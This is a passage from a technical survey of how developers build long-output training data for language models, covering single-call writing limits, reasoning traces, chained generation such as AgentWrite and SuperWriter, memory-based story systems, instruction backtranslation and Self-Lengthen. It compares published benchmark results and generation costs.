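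These are the maximums that providers allow, and there is less evidence on how much a model will write well in one call. The best recent figures are still those from *Lost in Stories*, where two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually wrote more than 6,000 words. At Google's ratio, 6,000 words is 7,500 to 10,000 tokens, or 6% to 8% of a 128,000-token limit. This is a lower bound, since the test doesn't show the length at which the models would have failed.

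He and colleagues asked for much longer texts, stories of up to 100,000 tokens in English and Chinese, using both simple and complex prompts. Most models were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens or 50 sections and fell short beyond that. The models tested were mostly from 2024, so the 10,000-token mark is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 can do.

Surprisingly, LongWriter-llama3.1-8B, which Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on their 6,000 long examples, kept to requested lengths of up to 100,000 tokens in the same test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini lost control of length on very long requests. In Bai and colleagues' own tests, no model reached 20,000 words, or about 33,000 tokens. The prompts in the later test specified a number of sections as well as a length, which may have helped the model keep going. But the test scored only length and section count,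 and a model can fill any number of sections by repeating itself, so the result is weak evidence that an eight-billion-parameter model can write a good text of 100,000 tokens.

Smaller open models have lower limits on output length, which is why the tests in *LARFT* stopped at 4,000 words. In *LongWeave*, larger models generally wrote better long texts than small ones, and the three smallest models all scored below 30%. GPT-4o, which tended to write short responses, scored 42.99%. Scores also fell clearly when the input was long, for instance when a model had to turn a lot of sales data into a report. This matters for developers who give the teacher source documents, since the teacher then has to handle both a long input and a long output in the same call.

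A developer in late 2026 can therefore expect a strong teacher to write several thousand words of reasonable prose in one call, and the newest models can very probably write more. The 128,000-token output limit does not guarantee a good 80,000-word book.

### Collecting reasoning traces

Reasoning traces have probably been the most common kind of long-output training data since early 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before giving its final answer. Developers can collect this reasoning with the same single-call method: they send the model a question, save its reasoning and answer, and train a student to produce both in sequence. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights and read its reasoning.

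Huang and colleagues show that a developer can reuse an existing dataset's questions without its answers. They used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to pick out the programming-contest problems from two open collections of questions with model-written answers, OpenThoughts and NVIDIA's Nemotron data. They then discarded the answers, sampled 80,000 questions, and generated new responses. Only 37,000 of the sampled questions were distinct, so each appeared about twice on average. This repetition is useful for traces because two solutions to the same problem may take different routes.

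The open dataset from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 examples from an early Gemini reasoning model, averaging about 4,700 tokens each. OpenR1-Math-220k, an open dataset that Hugging Face released in 2025, has DeepSeek-R1 traces for 220,000 mathematics problems. Hugging Face capped each response at 16,000 tokens after finding that R1 solved only about three quarters of the problems in under 8,000 tokens.

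The traces average 4,700 tokens, well below LongWriter-6k's 8,200, but a trace of 16,000 tokens is about twice as long as the average LongWriter-6k text. Trace length also varies differently, since it depends on the problem and no one specifies a word count.

Any cap leaves some traces unfinished. An unfinished trace has no final answer, so the developer cannot check it, and a student model trained on it learns from reasoning that never reaches a conclusion. OpenR1-Math-220k labels each trace as complete or incomplete, so users can filter out the unfinished ones.

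The traces that hit the cap are mostly for the hardest problems, so filtering them out removes the longest reasoning along with the failures. The dataset's maximum output length is then set by the developer's cap, perhaps chosen to save money, rather than by the teacher's own limit. For comparison, Huang and colleagues let their student model, Qwen3-8B, reason for up to 40,000 tokens when they tested it. Raising the cap and rerunning only the unfinished questions would cost more but would keep some of the hard problems.

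Coding agents produce even longer records. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) note that the record of one coding task, called a trajectory, often runs to 32,000 tokens or more. It includes the model's reasoning, the commands it runs and their results. To collect one, they point a teacher model at a random function in a code library, tell it vaguely that the function has some type of bug, and let it work for up to 115 steps, a limit it rarely reaches. The teacher then judges whether its change fits the request. If it doesn't, they try again with a different type of bug, for up to three attempts in total. About 2% of first attempts fail this check, and under 1% of tasks fail all three times.

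In a trajectory, the model writes a little at each step, and much of the record is program output that it only reads, so a trajectory is not a text written in a single call. Shen and colleagues collected more than 200,000 such trajectories. Training on them gives a student model plenty of practice with long contexts but does not train it to write a long essay.

Reasoning traces are at least continuous text by one model. A student trained on them learns to write thousands of tokens of reasoning, but its final answers are usually short. Evidence is mixed on whether this skill carries over to prose. In *LongWeave*, very large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did well at long writing, while small ones got stuck in their reasoning. The two groups differ in both size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on traces.

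### Terms of use and hidden reasoning

Developers of competing models may not be allowed to use the strongest teachers at all. In the versions in force during 2025, the terms of the three largest American providers all restricted training on their models' outputs:

- OpenAI's *Terms of Use* prohibited customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its terms for business customers made exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for unreleased tools that sort or classify data.
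- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibited customers from using its services to build a competing product without approval, and mentioned training competing AI models specifically.
- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it.

None of the OpenAI exceptions covers a developer who wants to teach another company's model to write long reports. Much depends on what "compete" means. A commercial chat model clearly competes, but it is less clear whether a small research model that a university never releases does. It is also unclear how far these terms apply to someone who only downloads a dataset and may never have accepted them. This matters in practice for long-output data because GPT-4o wrote all of LongWriter-6k's responses.

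Another obstacle is that by mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were showing customers only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, while charging for the full text. A summary is much shorter and omits many of the steps, so a student trained on it learns to write a short outline of an argument the teacher worked out. Muennighoff and colleagues collected their Gemini traces while the full reasoning was still visible, and a developer could not do the same with a later Gemini model.

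Developers have responded by using open models as teachers. The three that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 reasoning model, all have downloadable weights and fully visible reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and explicitly allows others to use it to train their own models. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 also allows training on the model's outputs, but if a developer distributes the resulting model, its name must begin with "Llama".

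## Building a long text from planned pieces

In 2024, GPT-4o wrote far less than requested when asked for 10,000 words, but it handled short requests well, scoring 91 for length on LongBench-Write requests for up to 2,000 words. Bai and colleagues used this ability in AgentWrite, a program that has the model plan a long text and write it in short pieces, then joins them. Using several model calls to produce one text is called chained generation. The training example pairs the original request with the joined text, so the student trains as though the teacher had written everything in one call.

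### How AgentWrite works

Take a request for a 10,000-word history of the Roman Empire.

1. **Plan.** The first prompt tells the model to break the request into subtasks, one per line, each covering one paragraph. Every line gives the paragraph's main point in detail and a word count between 200 and 1,000. The prompt asks for a plan that covers the whole request and warns against splitting it too finely.
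2. **Write.** The program calls the model once for each line of the plan. Each prompt contains the original request, the full plan, all the text written so far and the line for the next paragraph. The model may add a small subheading, but it has to output only the new paragraph and not repeat earlier text.
3. **Join and clean up.** The program puts the pieces end to end and deletes labels such as "paragraph 1", which the model sometimes adds at the start of a piece.

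"Paragraph" is a loose term here, since a piece of 1,000 words is more like a section.

The plan limits the length of the text. With at most 1,000 words per piece, a 30,000-word request needs at least 30 pieces. Yet the diagram Bai and colleagues use to explain the method shows a plan of only 15 paragraphs for such a request, which would produce at most 15,000 words if the model kept to the rules. The diagram is only an illustration, but in their tests on LongWrite-Ruler the chained texts did level off at about 20,000 words. Either short plans or pieces that fell short of their word counts would explain this.

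### The cost of rereading

Each call rereads everything written before it. If a text of $L$ words consists of $k$ equal pieces, the model rereads

$$R = \frac{L}{k}\left(0 + 1 + \dots + (k-1)\right) = \frac{L(k-1)}{2}$$

words of its own text. For 10,000 words in 20 pieces of 500, that is 95,000 words. Each call also reads the request and the plan, and a plan of 800 words would add another 16,000. A 20,000-word text in 500-word pieces means rereading 390,000 words, about four times as many. Using 1,000-word pieces for the 10,000-word text cuts the rereading to 45,000 words, but each call then has to produce a longer piece.

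Rereading the earlier text costs little. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) lists off-peak prices for DeepSeek-V4-Flash of $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens. At about 1.5 tokens per word, rereading 95,000 words would cost 3.2 cents and writing 10,000 words would cost 1 cent. Caching lowers the cost of rereading. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges only $0.007 per million tokens for that part when the next prompt starts the same way. AgentWrite's prompts suit caching because the request, the plan and the earlier text come first and only the last lines change. With perfect caching, the rereading would cost about 0.4 cents.

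Batch discounts are harder to use because each piece depends on the one before it. A text in 20 pieces needs 21 batches in sequence, including one for the plan. A developer can still generate thousands of texts in parallel, with each batch adding one piece to every text.

### Building LongWriter-6k

Bai and colleagues drew the 6,000 requests equally from the mostly Chinese GLM-4 data and the mostly English WildChat log. GPT-4o selected them by judging whether each candidate called for an article of more than 2,000 English words or 2,000 Chinese characters, a threshold that is easier to pass in Chinese. If the user had given no length, GPT-4o estimated the length the user probably wanted.

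GPT-4o then answered each request through AgentWrite. If a request specified no length, the planning step in effect set one, so GPT-4o partly determined the lengths in the dataset.

Afterwards Bai and colleagues removed texts that were too short and those whose plans had so many steps that the output broke down. The removed texts made up about 0.2% of the data, or roughly a dozen texts. The share is small partly because the filter looked only for those two failures. No step in the pipeline scored the writing, checked facts or revised a draft, so any other weaknesses in the chained texts went into the training data. Bai and colleagues suggest validation and refinement as future improvements.

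### What chaining gained and lost

Bai and colleagues tested AgentWrite on LongBench-Write by comparing GPT-4o's answers through AgentWrite with those it wrote in a single call. They used AgentWrite only for the 58 requests for 2,000 words or more, since GPT-4o could already handle the shorter ones. They also tested a parallel version, which writes all the pieces at the same time, so no call's prompt includes the text of another piece.

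| GPT-4o method | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality score, 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality score, 4,000–20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite, in sequence | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, in parallel | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

On the longest requests, AgentWrite raised the length score from 5.6 to 86.8 and the quality score by 2.2 points. The quality gain is too small to mean much, because there were only 27 of these requests and GPT-4o was judging its own writing, but it does suggest that the extra length did no serious harm to quality. On requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words, AgentWrite raised the length score by 12 points and lowered the quality score by nearly 3.

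The preprint of *LongWriter* breaks the quality score into six parts. Breadth and depth rose from 78.1 to 83.1, coherence fell from 95.2 to 93.3, and clarity fell from 93.8 to 89.6. Bai and colleagues describe both losses as about 2%, which understates the loss in clarity.

These averages also understate the effect, because they cover all 120 requests and the scores for the 62 short ones are identical by construction. If the whole change comes from the other 58, breadth and depth rose by about 10 points on those requests, while coherence fell by about 4 and clarity by about 9. The gain in breadth is unsurprising because a text several times as long has room for more material. Clarity may have fallen because of minor repetition in the chained texts. Bai and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes restated earlier content and often added summaries.

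Writing the pieces in parallel is faster and avoids rereading earlier ones, but it lowered the quality of the longest texts from 87.5 to 80.9. Bai and colleagues report a 6% loss in coherence. In the preprint's table, coherence is 88.5 for parallel writing, 93.3 for sequential writing and 95.2 for a single call. The pieces share a plan, but two of them can still both introduce Julius Caesar or give different dates for the same battle. For training data, the few cents that parallel writing saves per text are probably not worth the lower quality, and speed matters less when no user is waiting.

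### Later pipelines: images and revision

*LongWriter-V* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to models that take images as input. GPT-4o received the images along with the request, wrote an outline, and then wrote the text paragraph by paragraph. The dataset has 22,158 examples: 8,115 with one image, 6,313 with several images from the same category, and 7,730 whose task is to write a lecture script for a set of slides.

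The outputs average 2,037 words, well under half of LongWriter-6k's average, and some are very short, which Tu and colleagues attribute to simple instructions. Chaining can produce a long text only if the request has enough in it for the planner to divide up, and suitable requests were hard to find. The single-image requests came from a collection of 480,000 examples with an average answer of about 55 tokens, and only 8,115 examples passed the filters. Training on part of the new data took Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output past 3,000 words, whereas the models that Tu and colleagues had tested before stopped at about 1,000. But the longer outputs often had more repetition and more false statements about the images.

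*LongWriter-V* has no revision step in its writing pipeline. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SuperWriter*, added one, along with more planning. In their pipeline, GPT-4o plays several roles:

- In the planning stage, a writer and a commentator discuss the request and produce an outline with word counts.
- In the writing stage, a "thinker" lists the ideas and logic for each paragraph, and a "writer" then composes it with the preceding paragraph in view.
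- In the refining stage, a checker looks for contradictions, unclear passages and departures from the plan, and an editor fixes the paragraphs that need it.

This takes 30 to 40 calls per text. Showing the writer only the preceding paragraph cuts the rereading in the 20-piece example from 95,000 words to 9,500. But it also makes the writer more likely to contradict something ten paragraphs back, so the checker has to catch more contradictions.

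Wu and colleagues ran the pipeline on 4,000 requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of chatbot conversations. The complete record of a text, including the planning and notes, sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens, which is too long to train on easily. They therefore split each record into three training examples of at most 32,000 tokens: one from request to outline, one from outline to draft, and one from draft to final text. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the resulting 12,000 examples writes a text in three calls.

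They tested it on WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing prompts. A small judge model trained on human ratings scores the responses from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.43 |
| Trained on the pipeline's final texts only | 8.21 |
| Trained on all three stages | 8.47 |
| Trained on all three stages, then preference training | 8.51 |

The final texts alone account for about 70% of the total gain, and learning to plan, draft and refine adds 0.26 points. None of these versions leaves out only the refining stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of revision.

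The student scored 6.3 on prompts that test whether it meets a length requirement, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary Qwen model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the pipeline, which tends to write long texts even for short tasks. Mixing such data with short examples may avoid the problem.

*R2-Write* (2026) instead trains a model to reflect and revise within its own reasoning. *R2-Write* reports clearly higher scores on WritingBench than LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero, and gains on research writing and expert translation.

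In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) compared seven writing methods, including simplified versions of SuperWriter and three other planning pipelines, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No one method was best for single chapters, several chapters and whole books. SuperWriter came first for single chapters with a length limit but lost that advantage on whole books.

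The ranking of the outlines matched the ranking of the finished texts only moderately, so a good outline may not lead to a good text. This result is tentative because Song scored about 89 outline cases and only a small subset of finished texts, and the same model wrote and judged them. The task was also to recover an outline from an existing text, not to plan a new one.

### Later pipelines: retrieval and memory

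AgentWrite gives the model no sources, so the facts in a chained history of Rome come from what GPT-4o learned in training. Other pipelines look up evidence for each section. In *RH-RAG* (2026), each call receives the outline of one section, the most relevant passages from a document collection, and two summaries instead of the full earlier text. One summary covers the previous section in a sentence or two, and the other covers the whole document so far. A small model updates both after each section, so the prompt stays about the same size as the document grows.

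In *Beyond Outlining*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues object to fixing an outline before the writing starts. Their system, WriteHERE, repeatedly splits a task into smaller retrieval, reasoning and writing tasks, and keeps planning as it writes. In *LongDPO*, Ping, Zeng and colleagues use a shared memory pool to keep facts accurate across the steps of a long text.

The best measurements of memory come from Wan and Chen, who had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna write stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. They compared a single call with several systems that chain calls together. One of these, RollSum, rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter and gives the next call only the outline and that summary.

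Their own system, NSTAgent, instead keeps a structured record with an entry for each character's current situation, a list of past events, and a list of unresolved plot points, such as planted clues. If a character loses a key in chapter 3, the model updates that character's entry and lists the key as unresolved. The key stays on the list until a later chapter deals with it, whereas a summary may drop it because it seemed minor at the time. The model can also search or reread earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them.

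Wan and Chen had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, count contradictions per 10,000 words and rate writing quality from 1 to 10. When it read a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words at once, it missed many contradictions. They therefore counted only contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words, checked against everything before them.

| Story length and method | Contradictions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Contradictions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Quality, GPT-5.6 Luna |
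|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words, single call | 9.3 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 words, RollSum | 9.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 words, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 100,000 words, RollSum | 11.8 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 words, NSTAgent | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna did about equally well with a summary and with a structured record. At 100,000 words, the record led to 23% fewer contradictions than the summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39% fewer for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Removing parts of NSTAgent also increased contradictions. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters.

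Chaining calls can also make a text worse. With both models, two older systems in the comparison, StoryWriter and DOME, scored lower on quality than a single call. DOME, which stores the story's facts as a network of linked entities, needed about 3,500 calls for one 10,000-word story and got the lowest quality scores, 4.9 and 7.0.

None of the chained systems in this comparison rereads the whole text as AgentWrite does, so it isn't clear that a memory is better than full rereading at 10,000 or 20,000 words. Memory doesn't necessarily save money at that length either. NSTAgent processed about 712,000 input tokens per 10,000-word story, while AgentWrite rereads 95,000 words, or about 146,000 tokens. Most of the difference comes from NSTAgent's 68 calls per story, each of which sends the record again. At 100,000 words, full rereading becomes impractical for models with a 128,000-token context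 window, because the story alone is about 154,000 tokens.

### Why not chain for the user directly?

AgentWrite can answer users directly as well as build datasets, which seems to make a specially trained model unnecessary. On the longest LongBench-Write requests, GPT-4o with AgentWrite scored 6.5 points higher on length and 10 points higher on quality than LongWriter-9B, the GLM-4-9B student trained on LongWriter-6k. Part of the quality gap may exist because GPT-4o, which also judged quality, gave its own writing higher scores.

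Bai and colleagues reply that AgentWrite works less well on the smaller models that a student would replace, and that its rereading takes a lot of compute. They ran AgentWrite on GLM-4-9B-chat, the ordinary chat model built from the same base model as LongWriter-9B.

| Model and method | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality score, 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality score, 4,000–20,000 words |
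|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-chat, single call | 37.9 | 84.8 | 0.2 | 78.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat, AgentWrite | 85.5 | 82.7 | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| LongWriter-9B, single call | 76.0 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| LongWriter-9B after preference training, single call | 76.8 | 85.7 | 90.3 | 81.6 |

On requests above 4,000 words, LongWriter-9B came much closer to the requested length than GLM-4-9B-chat with AgentWrite, at about the same quality. Between 2,000 and 4,000 words, GLM-4-9B-chat with AgentWrite beat LongWriter-9B on both length and quality. Averaged over both measures and all 120 requests, the two scored 80.8 and 80.5 respectively. The version of LongWriter-9B with preference training scored 84.0, and Bai and colleagues consider it the fairest comparison because GLM-4-9B-chat also had preference training. So the trained model has an advantage, but a modest one outside the longest requests.

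Since 2024, cost has become a weaker reason to train a model to replace the pipeline, because caching removes most of the price of rereading earlier text. A trained model is still simpler to run. LongWriter-9B wrote 10,000 tokens in about 55 seconds on one GPU, with no planning call and no program to manage the pieces. *SuperWriter* falls between a pipeline and a single call, since its student model needs three calls to do what took the original pipeline 30 to 40.

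Stronger models can now write texts of around 10,000 words in a single call, without chaining or a special student. In Wan and Chen's tests, 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's first single-call attempts at a 10,000-word story came within 20% of the requested length, and their quality matched that of chained stories, though NSTAgent's stories had 14% fewer contradictions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash managed the length on only 21% of its first attempts, so weaker models can still benefit from chaining or a special student.

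Wan and Chen argue against training models to write novels at all, on the grounds that good examples of that length are extremely scarce and the compute needed for training rises with the square of the length. Chaining can produce the missing examples. NSTAgent's 100,000-word stories cost $1.32 each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so 6,000 of them would cost about $7,900. Training on them is the harder problem, because each story would exceed the 128,000-token window of the base models that Bai and colleagues trained. A developer could instead split each story into chapter-sized examples, much as *SuperWriter* split its records, but a student model trained that way would still have to write novels through chained calls.

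## Starting from human documents or the model's own drafts

Chained generation builds a long output from many short calls to a strong model. A developer can also start from existing long, human-written documents, or have a weaker model expand its own drafts.

### Writing the instruction last

Instruction backtranslation takes an existing text as the response and has a model write an instruction that could have led to it. The name comes from machine translation, where someone building an English-to-French system may have plenty of French text with no English version. A model translates that text into English, and the builder trains the system on the machine-translated English paired with the original French. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) describes a later adaptation to instructions, in which researchers first train a model on a small set of question-answer pairs to predict the question from the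 answer, then run it over a large collection of texts.

The method suits long output because the model has to write only a short instruction, so its own output ceiling doesn't matter.

Pham and colleagues built Suri this way, except that they prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write the instructions. The 20,000 texts come in nearly equal parts from fan fiction, books and web pages. Half form the training set, and the rest are for validation and testing. Three hired annotators checked 30 instructions against their texts. On average, the texts fully met about 87% of the constraints in their instructions and partly met the others.

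Pham and colleagues also wanted to use preference training, which normally needs a better and a worse response to the same instruction. Judging which of two 4,000-word stories better follows ten constraints is slow and expensive, so they kept one response and varied the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo edited each constraint slightly so that the text no longer fully satisfied it. A constraint asking for a story set in winter might now ask for summer. The student then learned to treat the text as more probable after the true instruction than after the corrupted one. The quantity to minimize is

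$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y \mid x_w)}{\text{odds}(y \mid x_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

where $y$ is the text, $x_w$ the true instruction, $x_l$ the corrupted one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\lambda$ a weight, here 0.4. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. If the ratio of the two odds is $r$, the second term works out to $\lambda \log(1 + 1/r)$. A student that ignores the difference between the instructions has $r = 1$ and a penalty of $0.69\lambda$. At $r = 10$ the penalty is only about $0.1\lambda$.

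When asked for 5,000 tokens, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote about 1,100. After fine-tuning on Suri, it wrote about 4,800 with plain SFT and about 5,100 when training also used the corrupted instructions.

Human annotators then compared the two students on 30 test instructions with 321 constraints in total. The plain SFT student fully met 67% of the constraints and the other student 68%, and each missed 16% entirely. The annotators preferred the other student's texts for coherence (72% of comparisons), informativeness (73%) and readability (67%). The corrupted instructions were meant to make the student follow more constraints, but they seem to have improved the writing instead. With 30 instructions and two annotators, the preference is suggestive at best.

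The annotators also found that the plain SFT student sometimes left stories unfinished. Pham and colleagues attribute this to their training data, where some stories have no ending because they cut long texts off at 5,024 words.

Bai and colleagues later tested the student trained with corrupted instructions on LongBench-Write. Its length score was 66.6 on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words, about level with GPT-4o, and 22.6 on longer requests, where GPT-4o scored 5.6. But its overall quality score, 53.5, was the lowest of any model they tested. Suri is entirely in English and half the test is in Chinese, though Bai and colleagues say the English half shows similar trends. The judge, GPT-4o, is another reason for caution. When Pham and colleagues asked it whether long texts met their constraints, its answers matched the human majority's only 39% of the time.

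### Why the same method failed in LongWriter

Bai and colleagues also tried backtranslation, using 6,000 pretraining documents. The model GLM-4-Long picked out the better-written documents and wrote instructions for them, but a student trained on this data did slightly worse on LongBench-Write than one trained with no long examples.

| Long examples added | Overall score | Length score | Quality score |
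|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 48.1 | 77.1 |
| 6,000 backtranslated documents | 60.4 | 44.8 | 76.0 |
| 6,000 texts from AgentWrite | 80.5 | 78.6 | 82.3 |

(The paper prints 70.0 for the quality of the second student, but its overall score and its scores for each range of lengths both imply 76.0, so 70.0 is almost certainly a misprint.)

Bai and colleagues suggest two causes, messy web text and unrealistic instructions. Messy text is the weaker explanation. Bad formatting doesn't make a 10,000-word web page any shorter, so noise should hurt quality more than length. But quality dropped by about one point, while the length score on the longest requests stayed at 0.

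The mismatch in instructions explains the length result better. Suppose 180,000 ordinary-looking requests mostly have short responses and 6,000 odd-looking ones have long responses. The student can fit both groups by writing long responses only when a request looks odd, but it will then give short answers to the ordinary-looking requests in the test. The AgentWrite texts answered real user requests, so the student could not separate the groups this way.

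Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, found that backtranslation can work. They combined 3,000 Suri examples with 3,000 Chinese web texts of 2,000 to 8,000 words. Their test, LonGen, has 240 prompts in English and Chinese that ask for 2,000 to 8,000 words. Results were poor when they used Suri or LongWriter-6k as published, because the instructions often had no length requirement or an unsuitable one. After they wrote suitable lengths into the instructions, the backtranslated data raised the length score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 3.4 to 58.3 out of 100, compared with 58.5 for data that GPT-4o had written in planned pieces.

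The same backtranslated data failed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored only 18.5 for length and often repeated itself. Its quality score fell from 79.4 to 43.0. Quan and colleagues suspect that the two models saw different amounts of human writing in pretraining, but they also trained the two with different software, so the cause remains unclear.

Quan and colleagues' success with Qwen2 doesn't prove that the lack of stated lengths caused the failure in *LongWriter*, because they started from finished chat models, while Bai and colleagues started from a base model and mixed in 30 general examples for every long one. But together the two experiments support the view that long responses alone do not raise the student's maximum output length. The student also needs instructions that let it tell when a long response is expected, and a stated word count is the clearest signal.

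### Using the document as source material

A newer approach keeps the document but has a model write the response. For *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected web texts and books on the humanities and social sciences and had Qwen3-30B-A3B clean them up and write an instruction for each. The same model then answered each instruction, using the document as a source of facts, tone and wording.

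They compared this with plain backtranslation from the same documents by training three base models on each dataset. Each score below is an average across eight skills, including writing.

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Plain backtranslation | Model answers, document in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 37.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.7 | 43.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.4 | 37.0 | 47.8 |

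Plain backtranslation left two of the three models worse than no fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues also found that a student trained on the documents predicted its target text less confidently than one trained on model answers, so human documents may be harder to learn from. These results give some support to the first of Bai and colleagues' reasons, since even cleaned-up web text was a poor target.

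Peng and colleagues also scored the texts against a quality rubric. The documents scored 50.8, answers written from the instruction alone scored 54.3, and answers written with the document also provided scored 54.9. The last two scores are too close to show which kind of answer is better. The model that wrote the answers also appears to have judged the texts, so the scores may be biased toward its own style.

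However, the method produces answers shorter than their source documents, with averages of 1,660 and 2,144 tokens. When a model writes the response in a single call, its usual output length limits the response again, no matter how long the source is.

### Expanding the model's own drafts

Quan and colleagues' own method, Self-Lengthen, needs neither long documents nor a stronger model. It starts with an ordinary chat model and uses two copies of it, a generator that drafts and an extender that makes drafts longer. One round works like this:

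1. **Collect instructions.** The program shows the model two instructions from a pool of user requests and has it write a third. The model then discards those that don't suit a long response.
2. **Draft.** The generator answers each instruction.
3. **Expand the first half.** The extender receives the first half of the draft and rewrites it at about twice the length. The program then drops the last third of this expansion, so that the text doesn't come to an abrupt end in the middle.
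4. **Expand the rest.** The extender receives the whole draft together with the expansion so far, and continues from there to the end. The program can repeat steps 3 and 4 up to three times.
5. **Retrain.** The generator trains on pairs of instruction and expanded text, so it learns to write the longer version directly. The extender trains to turn drafts into expanded texts. The program deletes 15% of the lines from these drafts at random, which makes the extender practice filling in missing material.

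Given a draft of 1,000 words, the extender turns the first 500 words into about 1,000, and the program keeps about 670 of them. The extender then expands the remaining two thirds of the draft into about 1,330 words, for a total of about 2,000. No single call produces more than about 1,330 words, but the generator trains on the full text and can write drafts of about 2,000 words in the next round.

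A sampling rule that favors longer texts speeds up the growth in length. The program discards each text with probability $\min(1, 2(1-r)^3)$, where $r$ is the text's rank by length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. It therefore always discards the shortest fifth of the texts and keeps a text of median length 75% of the time. Quan and colleagues say that this removes about half the texts, but the formula gives about 40%.

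Average length roughly doubled each round, from about 1,000 words at the start to about 8,000 after three rounds. Quan and colleagues then pooled the texts from all rounds, added a length requirement to each instruction and fine-tuned the original model on the result. They say the Qwen2.5 models use the method.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar effect on a task with checkable answers, writing chains of computer commands. After training on chains of two to four commands that it had joined itself, a model became more accurate on chains of up to six, with a gain of 21.4 points on six-command chains between the first and third rounds. When the model trained on its own direct answers instead, its accuracy was near zero on chains of more than two commands. The longest chain is much shorter than an essay, but the result supports the idea that a model can build longer training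 examples than it can write in one attempt.

### How good the expanded texts are

Quan and colleagues filter the expanded texts with simple rules. They drop a text if it is less than 20% longer than the draft, repeats phrases excessively, doesn't end with normal punctuation, or switches to another language. None of these rules would catch padding. In their example, a story about a boy who finds a magic book grows from 553 words to 1,071 by adding headings, description and several more reflections on the magic in the boy's heart, but hardly any new events.

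GPT-4o's quality scores fell only slightly as the generated texts grew longer. On LonGen, models trained on the final data did at least as well as those trained on the two alternatives.

| Training data | Length score, Qwen2-7B | Quality score, Qwen2-7B | Length score, Llama-3.1-8B | Quality score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.4 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 79.4 |
| Backtranslation | 58.3 | 85.7 | 18.5 | 43.0 |
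| GPT-4o, planned pieces | 58.5 | 85.5 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| Self-Lengthen | 60.5 | 85.8 | 51.6 | 83.4 |

Self-Lengthen and the GPT-4o data differ by about two points on length and less than one on quality, too little to show that either is better. A seven-billion-parameter model therefore produced training data about as useful as GPT-4o's.

Quan and colleagues also had people rate 15 examples from each method, with responses of 2,000 to 8,000 words. The raters scored Self-Lengthen's responses higher than both GPT-4o's chained texts and the human-written texts in the backtranslated set. The result is surprising, but the test was weak. The sample was small, and the raters had GPT-4o's summary and analysis of each text to help them. A summary leaves out the repetition and padding that a reader of 8,000 words would notice. Many of the human texts came from Suri, where some had been cut off before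 the end.

Three rounds may also be near a safe limit. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports that small models lose complex sentence structure when they train repeatedly on their own samples.

### Adding a plan to a finished text

Backtranslation generates an instruction for an existing text. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) also generate the reasoning, by searching for a plan that could have led from the request to the finished text. They then train a student model to write the plan before the text. Their dataset, DeepWriting-20K, has 20,000 such plans.

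The search needs a way to tell a good plan from a bad one, and they use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text $y$ of $n$ tokens, a request $x$ and a plan $z$, it is

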